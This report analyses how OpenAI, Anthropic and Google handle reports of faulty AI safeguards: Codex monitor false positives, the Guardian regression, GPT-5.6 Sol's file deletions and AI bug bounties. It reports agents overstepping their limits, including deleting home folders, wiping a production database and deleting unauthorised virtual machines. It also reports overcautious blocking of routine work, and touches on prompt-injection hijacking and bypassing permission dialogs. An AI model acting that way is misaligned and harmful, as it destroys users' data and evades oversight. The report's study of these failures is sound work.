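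OpenAI directs people to report mistaken rerouting through /feedback, a private channel like Claude Code's command of the same name. The monitor checks prompts, actions and outputs, so an engineer investigating a mistake may need all three. A diagnostic file can also help, and since November 13 users have been able to save one to their own computer from Codex's report editor, even when uploads are disabled.

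OpenAI asks users to limit the sensitive information they share even when they contact support directly. It asks Daybreak users reporting a block to send the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID if they have it, and a short description with sensitive details removed. It tells them not to include secrets or exploit targets unless it specifically asks for them.

A public issue usually contains less of the original session than a /feedback report, but other users can see it. The subscriber in February could point to an existing issue as a sign that the switch had affected someone else, which a person who had used only /feedback would not have known. Public issues are also dated, so outsiders can see how long a problem has lasted.

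*Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan's independent guide to the tool, cites one such issue from February and three from April. In the April cases, the monitor flagged one user reorganizing an interface, another preparing an entry for a machine learning competition, and a third working on a video downloader with their own browser cookies. Someone from OpenAI replied to the first April issue, "Thanks for reporting. This will help us tune our classifier". So OpenAI says it uses public issues for the same purpose as private feedback, though it didn't tell the user in that reply whether anything had changed.

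The best way to report a false positive would be to send the session privately and open a public issue with the date, the version, a general description of the work and an ID that lets OpenAI match the issue to the session. Others could then confirm the problem without seeing the code.

### The Guardian regression

Codex has a second safety system that people can easily confuse with the cybersecurity monitor. By default, Codex's sandbox blocks internet access and changes to files outside the current project. Codex asks for approval when it needs to go beyond those limits, and users can let a separate AI agent, called Auto-review or the Guardian, decide for them. OpenAI explained in April that constant approval requests hold up work and that tired or inexperienced users approve commands they don't understand. Some had given blanket permission to every command beginning with "python".

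The Guardian considers what the user wanted, the likely effect of the action and a written policy. OpenAI says it is supposed to block, among other things, sending private data to untrusted destinations and destructive actions that may be irreversible.

On July 9, OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line tool with new instructions for the Guardian. Vaughan reports in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that the Guardian then began to treat an ordinary "git push" to a private repository as data theft. A push copies a programmer's changes to a server, often one run by a company such as GitHub. Because this sends private code elsewhere, the Guardian has to recognize that the programmer chose and trusts the destination. A small change in the instructions could affect that judgment in thousands of projects at once.

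Version 0.144.2 restored the old policy on July 13. According to the changelog entry, which Vaughan quotes, the reason was "a prompting regression", meaning a change to the instructions had made the Guardian worse. The entry also mentions restoring the earlier request format and tool behavior, so the policy's wording may not have been the only problem.

The evidence about the blocked pushes is weaker. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) confirms the July 9 release date, but its summary of the changes doesn't mention the Guardian. Vaughan cites the release notes for the blocked pushes, not a user's report, and none of the issues the article lists by number concerns a push. One of them, #32468 from July 11, falls within the four days, but it is about hidden responses, which suggest the cybersecurity monitor was the cause. Users may well have reported the pushes elsewhere, or OpenAI may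 have noticed the problem in its own data. The rollback is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can correct this kind of mistake quickly, but not that public issues prompted the correction.

### Why one repair took four days

Complaints about the cybersecurity monitor lasted much longer. Vaughan counts at least ten substantial issues filed from April to July by people doing system administration, government work and routine maintenance of their own code, though one of them, #12171, is probably from February, since its number is close to that of another February issue. In late August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) still described flags that carried over into unrelated sessions and remained after the user logged out.

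Ten issues in several months say little about how often the monitor was wrong, but they do show that the problem outlasted several models. The two systems differ in ways that help explain this:

| | Guardian | Cybersecurity monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Actions that need approval | Prompts, actions and outputs |
| Where its rules are | In Codex's public code repository | In internal policies and trained models |
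| How users can date a change | By the version of Codex | Only by when its behavior changes |
| What OpenAI can restore | The previous instructions | No earlier version known to work well |

A user who suspected the Guardian could try the same push on version 0.144.0 and the previous version. If only the new version blocked it, the cause had to be among the changes between the two. OpenAI could then simply restore the old instructions, which had caused fewer problems.

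No such comparison was possible for the monitor, which had been flagging harmless work since its first weeks. Removing it would have left OpenAI without a safeguard that its safety framework required. The company could reduce false positives by flagging less, which would miss more dangerous requests, or by using new examples and rules to make the monitor more accurate. The second option takes time, as it did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

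The task also kept changing as models became more capable. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 and then to Astra within seven months, and a request that posed little risk with one model could be more dangerous with the next. The complaints came from many kinds of work as well. Vaughan argues that the monitor reacts to words such as "token" and "payload" and ignores the user's intent. That may describe some of its mistakes, but a list of words to ignore would probably not fix them because the monitor's second stage reasons about the content.

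Vaughan also argues, correctly, that no set of tests can guarantee that new instructions for a system like the Guardian will be an improvement, but tests can catch a large mistake before release. If new instructions wrongly blocked 10% of harmless pushes, a test of 50 varied harmless pushes would have a 99.5% chance of revealing at least one block (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995). OpenAI would also need to test examples of real data theft, or it might approve instructions that let everything through.

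The same concern applies to the rollback. According to Vaughan, the new instructions were meant to make the Guardian better at detecting dangerous actions. When OpenAI restored the old ones, it got rid of the false positives but also gave up any improvement in detection, in the same month that Codex deleted some users' files. Users could tell that the false positives were gone when their pushes went through again, but they couldn't tell which dangerous actions, if any, the older instructions would miss.

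## Codex deleting users' files in July 2026

When OpenAI restored the Guardian's old instructions on July 13, users were already reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's new flagship model, had deleted their files through Codex. The rollback was probably unrelated to the deletions, because most of the ones OpenAI investigated happened in sessions that ran without the Guardian. The deletions were under-refusals, unlike the Guardian's mistaken blocks.

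*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) described three reports. Matt Shumer's screenshot showed Codex running rm -rf on his Mac, a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a production database, and the model told him it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Such tests often empty a database so that each run starts from the same state, which is harmless only on a test copy. Joey Kudish said Sol finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. It gave a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, a second agent that handles part of a job, and the subagent started deleting files from his home folder. Kudish recovered them from backups.

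### The HOME error

Thibault Sottiaux's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced on July 16, blamed a mistake with the HOME variable. Many command-line programs keep their settings in the user's home folder and use HOME to find it. A programmer who wants to run a test without touching those settings can:

1. create an empty temporary folder;
2. set HOME to the location of that folder;
3. run the test, which now keeps its settings there;
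4. delete the temporary folder.

If the last command deletes whatever folder HOME points to, it is safe only if the second step worked. If HOME still has its original value, the command deletes the user's real home folder. This can happen, for example, if a model sets HOME in one shell, the program that runs typed commands, and cleans up in another, where HOME keeps its old value. Sottiaux didn't publish the faulty command, so the exact mistake may have been different.

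Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's case but not the other two. Emptying database tables doesn't involve HOME, and Kudish blamed the path given to the subagent. Sottiaux said only that the HOME error was the most common pattern in the "handful of reports" his team had investigated.

### What the sandbox and automatic review could have stopped

Under the default sandbox settings described in OpenAI's documentation, Codex could have deleted files in Shumer's and Kudish's projects but not the rest of their home folders. Those settings also block internet access, which would have protected Lemos's database if it was on another server, unless he had allowed the connection.

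*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) argues that any one of Codex's four safeguards (the sandbox, requests for the user's approval, a detector for dangerous commands, and the Guardian) would have prevented the reported deletions. This is convincing for the sandbox but less so for the detector and the Guardian. Vaughan writes that the detector works whatever the approval settings and already recognized `rm -rf`, yet Shumer's screenshot shows such a command running. The detector either missed that form of the command or didn't work in his session.

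The Guardian had also approved an earlier harmful deletion. In issue #18840, from April 2026, Codex was rewriting a user's project from Python to Go. It decided the rewrite was complete enough to begin cleaning up, the Guardian approved the deletion, and the user lost the whole project. To catch the mistake, the Guardian would have had to judge whether the rewrite was finished, which is much harder than recognizing a dangerous command.

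Some people had turned the sandbox off because it was too restrictive. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user wrote that Codex couldn't create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts, so they gave it full access. A day later, Codex deleted about 240 GB of their data. OpenAI had introduced automatic review in April as an alternative for such users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains that users previously had to choose between frequent approval requests and a full-access mode with less oversight. Complaints that a safeguard blocks harmless work can therefore also help prevent deletions, because frustrated users may turn the safeguard off.

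### What OpenAI had recorded before release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, includes a test of whether a model can finish a task without overwriting changes a user has made in the same workspace. Sol avoided overwriting them 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5, so it failed about 40% more often. Both models scored 44% on a stricter measure that also required them to complete the task correctly.

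OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful about overwriting data. It dropped these instructions for GPT-5.6 and relied on training instead, so that the model could work more independently. That change may partly explain the lower score.

OpenAI also simulated how Sol would behave in its employees' coding sessions. Sol took more actions than GPT-5.5 at severity level 3, which covers behavior that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one real internal session, a user had authorized Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It ended active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

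Vaughan gives the simulated rates of severity 3 behavior as 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5, and argues that someone who triggers thousands of actions a day is bound to see a destructive one within a working week. If 0.019% applied independently to each of 5,000 actions, the chance of at least one severity 3 action would be 61% (1 − 0.99981⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), which is not a certainty but is well above the 14% at GPT-5.5's rate. The chance of a deletion would be lower, because severity 3 also includes behavior such as disabling monitoring or uploading private data.

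OpenAI therefore knew before release that Sol was more likely to exceed its instructions, and it advised people to supervise Sol during long coding tasks. But neither the overwriting test nor the published examples involved a deleted home folder. Users' reports gave OpenAI a specific error to fix.

### From the first reports to the August fix

Shumer had posted about his loss by July 12, the date of the earliest news article that Vaughan cites.

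| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.6 system card |
| July 12 | TechTimes covers the deletion on Shumer's Mac |
| July 14 | TechCrunch reports repeated warnings from users |
| July 16 | Sottiaux explains the HOME error, and OpenAI releases Codex 0.144.5 |
| August 4 | Codex deletes a Windows user's home folder in a different way |
| August 20 | Renascence, a consultancy, reports that OpenAI has fixed the fault |

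Version 0.144.5 recognized more ways of writing a forced deletion and showed clearer explanations for rejected commands. Vaughan links the release to the reports because of its timing, and the link is plausible. However, a list of dangerous commands can't cover every way to delete a folder.

The rest of Sottiaux's statement, in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, listed an updated "developer message" among the planned measures. The Decoder took this to mean documentation for developers, but a developer message is normally a set of standing instructions to the model. OpenAI was therefore probably adding cautious instructions again, a week after publishing its decision to leave them out. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reported that Sottiaux also promised a detailed post-mortem "in the coming days".

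The larger fix came in August. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, which summarizes Sottiaux's account, OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and added reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behavior. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which cites The Decoder, adds that OpenAI made it harder to turn on full access by accident. The article also says Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command, a broader promise than checking only high-risk deletions.

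The instruction about HOME would not have helped Lemos, whose database was unrelated to that variable. The added training might have helped if it made the model more careful with destructive actions in general. Checking targets is the most dependable protection against wrong paths because it doesn't rely on the model detecting its own mistake. Neither summary gives the rate of deletions after the fix.

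A case from August 4 shows how hard it is to get such checks right. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts issue #36937, in which a Windows user asked Codex to inspect records of earlier sessions. Codex wrote a command that made the shell run one of these records as a program instead of reading it. The record began with Codex's own safety instructions, which included `rm -rf $HOME` as an example of a forbidden command. The example was between backticks, which mark code in written text. The shell runs anything between backticks as a command, so it deleted the user's home folder.

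A detector that checked only the command Codex wrote would have found the name of a log file and no deletion. OpenAI could prevent this particular accident by describing forbidden commands in words. The issue was still open on August 18.

### The March reports on OpenAI's forum

Codex users had reported mass deletions four months earlier. On March 6, a user of the new Windows app wrote in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* that GPT-5.4 had deleted more than 370 GB, including installed programs and almost all of their personal files. They had bought an external drive for about 80 euros, and their recovery software estimated that recovery would take 18 days. Another user had asked Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project and lost 700 GB. Most users who described their settings had turned on full access.

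The person who started the thread suspected the Windows app because they had never had this problem with Codex in other editors. But others in the thread reported similar losses in WebStorm and VS Code, and one had been using GPT-5.3-Codex. So neither the app nor GPT-5.4 can explain all the cases.

A user in another thread, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, found a more specific cause. Codex had tried to delete a small test folder called "qa,comma" by passing a command from PowerShell to cmd, an older Windows shell. The command ran for about 14 seconds and emptied almost the whole project. Deleting a small folder should take almost no time, so the user concluded that the folder's name had been lost or misread between the two shells and that cmd had deleted the contents of the current folder instead.

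In February, Gizmochina (2026) had reported a case with a similar diagnosis, in which an AI-generated script meant to remove temporary Python folders wiped a developer's F: drive. The script put a backslash before each quotation mark, so the command passed from PowerShell to cmd targeted a single backslash, which Windows treats as the top folder of the current drive.

On March 19, 13 days after the first post, an OpenAI developer changed the instructions that Codex gives its models on Windows. *Add specific tool guidance for Windows destructive commands* (iceweasel-oai, 2026) bars the model from listing files in PowerShell and then passing them to cmd for deletion, and requires it to check that the full path is inside the intended folder before any recursive delete (one that includes everything in a folder). These rules match the forum user's diagnosis closely, but the change doesn't mention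 the forum, so OpenAI may have found the problem independently.

Some March deletions therefore probably had a different cause from the HOME error in July, but in both cases the model ran a command whose real target wasn't the intended one. The March rule about checking the full path could have caught the July mistake too, but OpenAI had written it only for Windows, and Shumer was using a Mac.

Other cases in the first thread remain unexplained. One person reported using the default permissions and seeing a sandbox error before their files disappeared. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* also includes a September 22 report of an emptied Documents folder on a Mac. The session had a sandbox and required approvals, and its log contained no command to delete the folder. The Trash had changed before the agent ran anything, so the poster suspected the app's setup process. If the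 poster is right, this was an ordinary software bug, not a failure of the model's caution.

### What a well-known reporter received

Shumer said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, contacted him and offered help. Within four days of the first press coverage, Sottiaux publicly explained the error that probably caused Shumer's loss.

On the forum in March, a reply signed "Tej" asked the first poster for logs, the preceding prompt and details of any approvals. These were the right questions, but the deletion had probably destroyed the logs along with everything else. The poster had already answered an AI support agent's questions by email and asked for a reply from OpenAI's actual team. Another user complained that an AI always answered these reports. An Australian who had lost months of work sent OpenAI a legal claim and asked it to preserve the session logs on its servers.

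Tej later escalated the thread, and someone signing as "Taylor" escalated the report about PowerShell and cmd. A later reply in the first thread said the team was aware and working to improve Codex on Windows. None of these replies explained the cause or mentioned the new rules of March 19.

OpenAI acted on the problem faster than the forum suggests. It changed its Windows instructions within 13 days, while the larger July fix may have taken up to 39 days from the first press coverage. Shumer's prominence probably brought him personal help and contributed to a public explanation, but little evidence suggests that it sped up the lasting repair. The cases also differ in that the July deletions involved OpenAI's newest flagship model, several developers complained at once, and the press was already interested. Even then, OpenAI's explanation didn't cover the loss of Lemos's database.

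The lack of an explanation in March had practical consequences. Someone who lost 1.5 TB while using GPT-5.6 Sol later found the old thread and wrote that they had thought the problem was new. A clear public warning might have persuaded them to keep a backup or leave the sandbox on.

Ordinary reports in August had mixed results at best. In *On August 12, 2026, between approximately 21:48 and 21:55, a recursive deletion*, a forum user described damage to Windows system folders, listed eight questions for OpenAI and offered to send logs privately. The post had no reply a day later, which is too soon to say it was ignored. The user avoided claiming a cause, which makes the report more reliable but leaves more work for OpenAI. Issue #36937 gave the exact cause but was still open after two weeks.

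The OECD's public monitor also recorded the July deletions, in an entry dated July 12. The OECD classified them as an "AI incident", meaning that harm had occurred, and listed the harm as economic or property damage to consumers and businesses. The entry doesn't mention full access, the sandbox or HOME, and it lists the system's task as "content generation", so someone searching the monitor for agents that run commands could miss it. Because the monitor builds its entries from news articles, it is more likely to include a case like Shumer's than a deletion reported only on a forum.

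## What AI bug bounties pay for and what they exclude

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on March 25, 2026, to cover dangerous flaws that don't count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. The program was already offering money for reports of harmful actions by OpenAI's AI agents when Codex deleted users' files that July. A reward gives people a reason to spend days proving that a fault is real, which few users will do for a forum post. It also lets a developer choose which faults people look for. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for certain under-refusals as well as for security flaws. Google's AI program pays for attacks that harm users or expose data or models, but not for getting a model to produce prohibited content. None of these programs pays for reports of over-refusals (false refusals).

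### From submission to payment

Suppose a researcher finds that text on a web page can make an OpenAI agent send a user's private messages to a stranger. The report goes through six steps:

1. OpenAI checks whether the flaw is in scope. The program covers harmful actions by agents, leaks of the company's own secrets, and ways around account controls such as bans. This flaw belongs to the first group, which includes attacks that use planted text to hijack someone else's agent.
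2. Staff try to reproduce it. A hijacking attack has to work at least 50% of the time.
3. They judge its severity. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the program follows the rules of OpenAI's older security bounty, with some additions. In a 2024 copy of those rules, OpenAI starts from the standard ratings of Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts both programs, and adjusts them for likelihood and impact.
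4. The report goes to the right team. OpenAI's safety and security staff both sort submissions and can move them between the two programs. A flaw that lets users see data beyond their permissions belongs in the security bounty.
5. OpenAI decides what to pay. The top reward is $7,500, for a severe, consistently reproducible problem that the researcher submits with clear steps for fixing or limiting it.
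6. The researcher may eventually publish. The 2024 rules require silence until OpenAI authorizes disclosure, which it aims to do within 90 days.

Anthropic's security bounty covers its infrastructure and code. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each report within three business days, which the published rules of Claude Code's tracker do not promise. When several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only for the first report, and only if it can reproduce the problem.

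Disclosure rules differ more between companies. Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose anything until it gives written permission. Google lets them request publication of most reports, and it automatically makes reports about its Chrome browser public 14 weeks after closing them as fixed.

OpenAI's safety program excludes jailbreaks, and other ways of getting around its content policy that cause no demonstrable harm. Its examples are rude language and information easily found with a search engine. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

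The 2024 rules were stricter. OpenAI explained then that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That still fairly describes most bad answers, which come from training. It is less true of agents, because engineers can sometimes stop a harmful action by changing a permission or checking a command before it runs.

The July deletions could have qualified, because Codex is in scope and a deleted home folder is material harm. But someone who lost files once and could not reproduce the deletion would have struggled to earn the top reward. A report like the one on OpenAI's forum in March, which traced a deletion to a misread folder name, would have had a better chance.

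### The 50% requirement

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from spring or early summer 2026, argues that the 50% threshold is far too high because a flaw that works in only one scenario can still do great damage. The objection is strong for hijacking: if 10,000 agents read the planted text, an attack that works 5% of the time will hijack about 500 of them.

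The threshold does make reports easier to check. If an attack works 50% of the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). For an attack that works 5% of the time, the engineer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance.

OpenAI may also apply the requirement less strictly than the post suggests. Its announcement mentions 50% only for hijacking. Under the program rules quoted in the post, OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. A researcher with logs showing ten successes in 200 attempts could meet that standard and save OpenAI most of the work of checking.

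### Larger prizes for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI offers large rewards for some of the jailbreaks that its public program excludes. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) was for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer many prohibited questions. It offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. Applications were open for three weeks.

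OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but reduced the test to five questions and covered the model only in the Codex desktop app. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) replaced these fixed rounds with a standing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. Researchers who find a method after a round ends no longer have to wait for the next one. They still have to state their affiliation and experience in an application and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

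Anthropic's maximum reward has risen too, from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 for a round in May 2025. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which has no end date, now pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are. The program runs on HackerOne, another bounty platform, and tests Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which follow a written list of principles about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers.

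Participants may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. This secrecy is easy to defend because a published method could help someone build a weapon before other developers had blocked it. But neither company's program page includes the number of successful entries or the repair times. Rewards could be rising because universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or because the companies now consider them more dangerous.

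Anthropic planned a similar program for cybersecurity. When the US government lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would invite researchers on HackerOne to submit possible cyber jailbreaks in the model. Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale, which would rate jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how broad that gain is, how easy they are to weaponize, and how easy they are to discover.

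### Google's rules for AI products

Google bases its rewards on the damage an attack does to a victim. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data through a flagship product, such as the Gemini app or the AI features in Google Search. Attacks that leak sensitive data can earn $15,000. Bonuses can bring a single reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

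The program does not pay for jailbreaks or other problems with the content of a model's output. A prompt injection, in which planted text gives a model new instructions, does not qualify by itself but can if, for example, it makes the model leak private data.

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explained that people should report content problems through the feedback buttons in Google's products. The buttons capture the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior. Many public complaints about Claude and Codex lacked those details, so this is a good reason to use the buttons. It is a weaker reason not to pay for these reports, because Google could get the same details by asking for a link to the feedback in a bounty report.

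### What the programs have produced

Soon after OpenAI's safety program launched, its Bugcrowd page showed two rewarded reports with an average payment of $500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. By the time of the Effective Altruism Forum post, the total was six, and the average payment over the previous three months had fallen to $250, the program's minimum. Even if all six reports had earned the maximum, OpenAI would have paid $45,000 in total, less than it now offers for one universal biology jailbreak.

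According to the post, the program started in July 2025, eight months before its public launch, so some of the six may be older than the announcement. The post's author thinks the low total most likely means that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. It's also possible that few researchers know about the program or that OpenAI interprets its scope narrowly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects or its reasons for rejecting them.

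The security bounty has a much longer record. Quinn counted 417 rewarded reports, with a recent average of $590.95 and a maximum reward of $100,000. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that in November OpenAI made exceptional critical findings eligible for up to $172,000 with bonuses.

By October 2025, Google had paid over $430,000 for reports about its AI products, more than OpenAI's safety program could have paid in six rewards. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo that April, where researchers filed more than 70 reports about AI and earned over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 per report. If the October total includes that event, those few days account for most of it. Inviting skilled people to examine particular products may therefore be more productive than running an open program.

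Payments are easier to count than repairs, which leave few public signs. One is a note in Anthropic's security policy from May 2026. Researchers had found ways to make Claude Code run commands without showing the user a permission dialog. Anthropic was working on a general fix and warned that it would probably close new reports of this kind as duplicates. Users of Claude Code's tracker rarely get such an explanation before a script closes their report. The policy does not give an expected date for the fix.

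### Floods of poor reports

Rewards also attract people who haven't found anything. In March 2026, Google reported a surge of AI-generated submissions to the program that pays for flaws in its open source software. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that some submissions described steps for triggering a flaw that the AI had made up. Others identified real coding mistakes, but in code that never runs or where they had little effect on security. Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain minor flaws.

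On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty program, which had paid between $100 and $31,337 for each valid flaw. It cited a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google would still process earlier submissions and accept reports about its software supply chain. Google plans to redesign the program and give an update in the first quarter of 2027. Its bounty for AI products remains open.

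A developer might close a program that still receives good reports because reviewing the invalid ones takes too much staff time. In a hypothetical program, staff spend 30 minutes on each submission. If they receive 100 submissions a month and 50 are valid, they spend one hour per valid report. If submissions rise to 1,000 and the number of valid ones stays at 50, they spend ten hours per valid report.

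Valid reports can also be a problem. Keverenge cites GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, as saying that Google was "completely overwhelmed" by vulnerabilities that AI models had found inside and outside the company. If so, stricter proof requirements would reduce false reports but still leave Google with more real flaws than it could quickly fix.

Other programs have had similar trouble. SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new reports because of an influx of AI-assisted research. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of each security flaw and may close unverified reports from AI tools as "Not Applicable".

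### Where false refusals fit

| Program | What it pays for | Position on false refusals | Where it sends them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful actions by agents, leaked company secrets, ways around account controls | Unmentioned | No channel named |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Universal biology jailbreaks | Unmentioned | No channel named |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks | Unmentioned | No channel named |
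| Anthropic security bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Excluded, along with other problems in model responses | An email address for model safety concerns |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that harm users or expose data or models | Unmentioned, but Google excludes content problems | In-product feedback |

Anthropic's email address is for "safety issues, jailbreaks, or similar concerns", so users may not know whether to report false refusals there. Under the 2024 rules of OpenAI's security bounty, complaints about model responses went to a separate feedback form, also without payment.

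A false refusal might occasionally qualify under OpenAI's exception for direct harm to users, for example if ChatGPT refused to give first aid instructions in an emergency, but OpenAI gives no example of this kind. The researcher would also need to propose a specific fix.

So people who want to be paid look for security flaws or cases where a model shows too little restraint, and developers depend on unpaid complaints to learn when it shows too much. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk. It offers nothing for showing that its classifier blocks an entire kind of harmless work, even if many customers lose time to the mistake.

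The imbalance can affect how developers repair a safeguard. After a researcher shows that a classifier missed something, the easiest response is often to make the classifier block more. Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Bounty reports didn't necessarily cause that decision. The four proposed measures of a jailbreak's severity do not include how many harmless requests a fix would block, so developers have to get that information elsewhere.

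### Why companies might still be right not to pay

Bounties pay for work that people would not otherwise do. Finding a universal biology jailbreak takes rare skill, and someone who found one by accident might prefer to keep using it rather than report it. False refusals are common, and people who encounter them often complain without being paid. Bounties therefore partly correct a bias in ordinary complaints, which include few reports of models complying with harmful requests.

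Paying for individual false refusals would also be very expensive. The hypothetical service described earlier wrongly blocks about 10,000 requests a day. At $250 each, OpenAI's minimum reward, they would cost $2.5 million a day if everyone claimed. A developer could also use a script to find refusals instead of waiting for customers to encounter them. Because the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, sending 1,000 would produce about one false refusal on average. Google's proof requirements can screen out reports of imaginary flaws, but not these reports, because the refusals would be real.

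Developers can run the same kind of script themselves, and they know about many false refusals in advance, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 with a broad biology filter. Paying outsiders to find these again would waste money.

These are good arguments against paying for each false refusal, but they apply less to expert diagnosis, such as judging a blocked protein task or finding what triggered a classifier in a long session. People who only want to finish their work have little reason to do either.

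Paying one reward per cause would be more practical. Anthropic already does this for security vulnerabilities that share an underlying problem. For false refusals, a company would pay one person for showing that a classifier reliably blocks a certain kind of harmless task and for isolating what triggers it. Staff might struggle to decide whether two refusals have the same cause, because a classifier's mistakes do not always come from one identifiable rule. A small private program would at least limit the number of disputes and automated submissions. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests many additions to the companies' programs but does not propose rewards for false refusals.

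Anthropic could begin by collecting reports of blocked harmless requests from the researchers it has already accepted. They have free access to its latest classifiers and know how to test them systematically, but they may use that access only for authorized attempts to defeat the safeguards. The payment rules give them no reason to record harmless requests they notice being blocked, and the nondisclosure agreement prevents them from publishing details about the classifiers without permission.

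## Shared report forms and legal reporting channels

People who can't earn a bounty for reporting a blocked request or a deleted folder can still report it if they find a form that accepts it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and built a shared form, FLARE-AI, that prepares one report for many recipients. The EU and California have also opened official channels, but mainly for failures that cause serious harm.

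### What the survey found

Four of the 12 systems belong to AI developers: two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google. Security organizations run three more, and Mozilla runs one, a bounty platform called 0DIN. The other four are the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AI Incident Database, a similar collection called AIAAIC, and the OECD's framework for reporting incidents. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also showed early versions of their form to 49 experts from 32 organizations, including AI developers, universities and bounty platforms.

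They identified five problems:

1. People can't easily find the forms or learn what will happen to a report. Of the 12 systems, three allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations.
2. The forms accept different things and classify them differently. Some take only security vulnerabilities, others only incidents. Several organizations use their own lists of harms, so a category on one form may have no match on another.
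3. The forms collect different amounts of information. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Most also lack standard fields for the model's version and access route.
4. Recipients rarely pass reports on. The survey found little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when other models could have the same weakness. Only two forms ask whether the flaw is already public, which recipients need to know to judge its urgency.
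5. Few forms explain what to do with evidence that is illegal to possess, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Someone who attached such an image to a report could be committing a crime.

The third and fourth problems make each other worse. A researcher who finds a flaw in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could report it on each company's security form and to the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies coordinate security fixes. The researcher would have to complete at least 30 required fields, many of them for the same information. In Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, said that people often look at one system without checking whether other companies' products share the weakness.

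Developers may share more than the survey could detect. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But the institute found the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

### Whether a false refusal is a flaw

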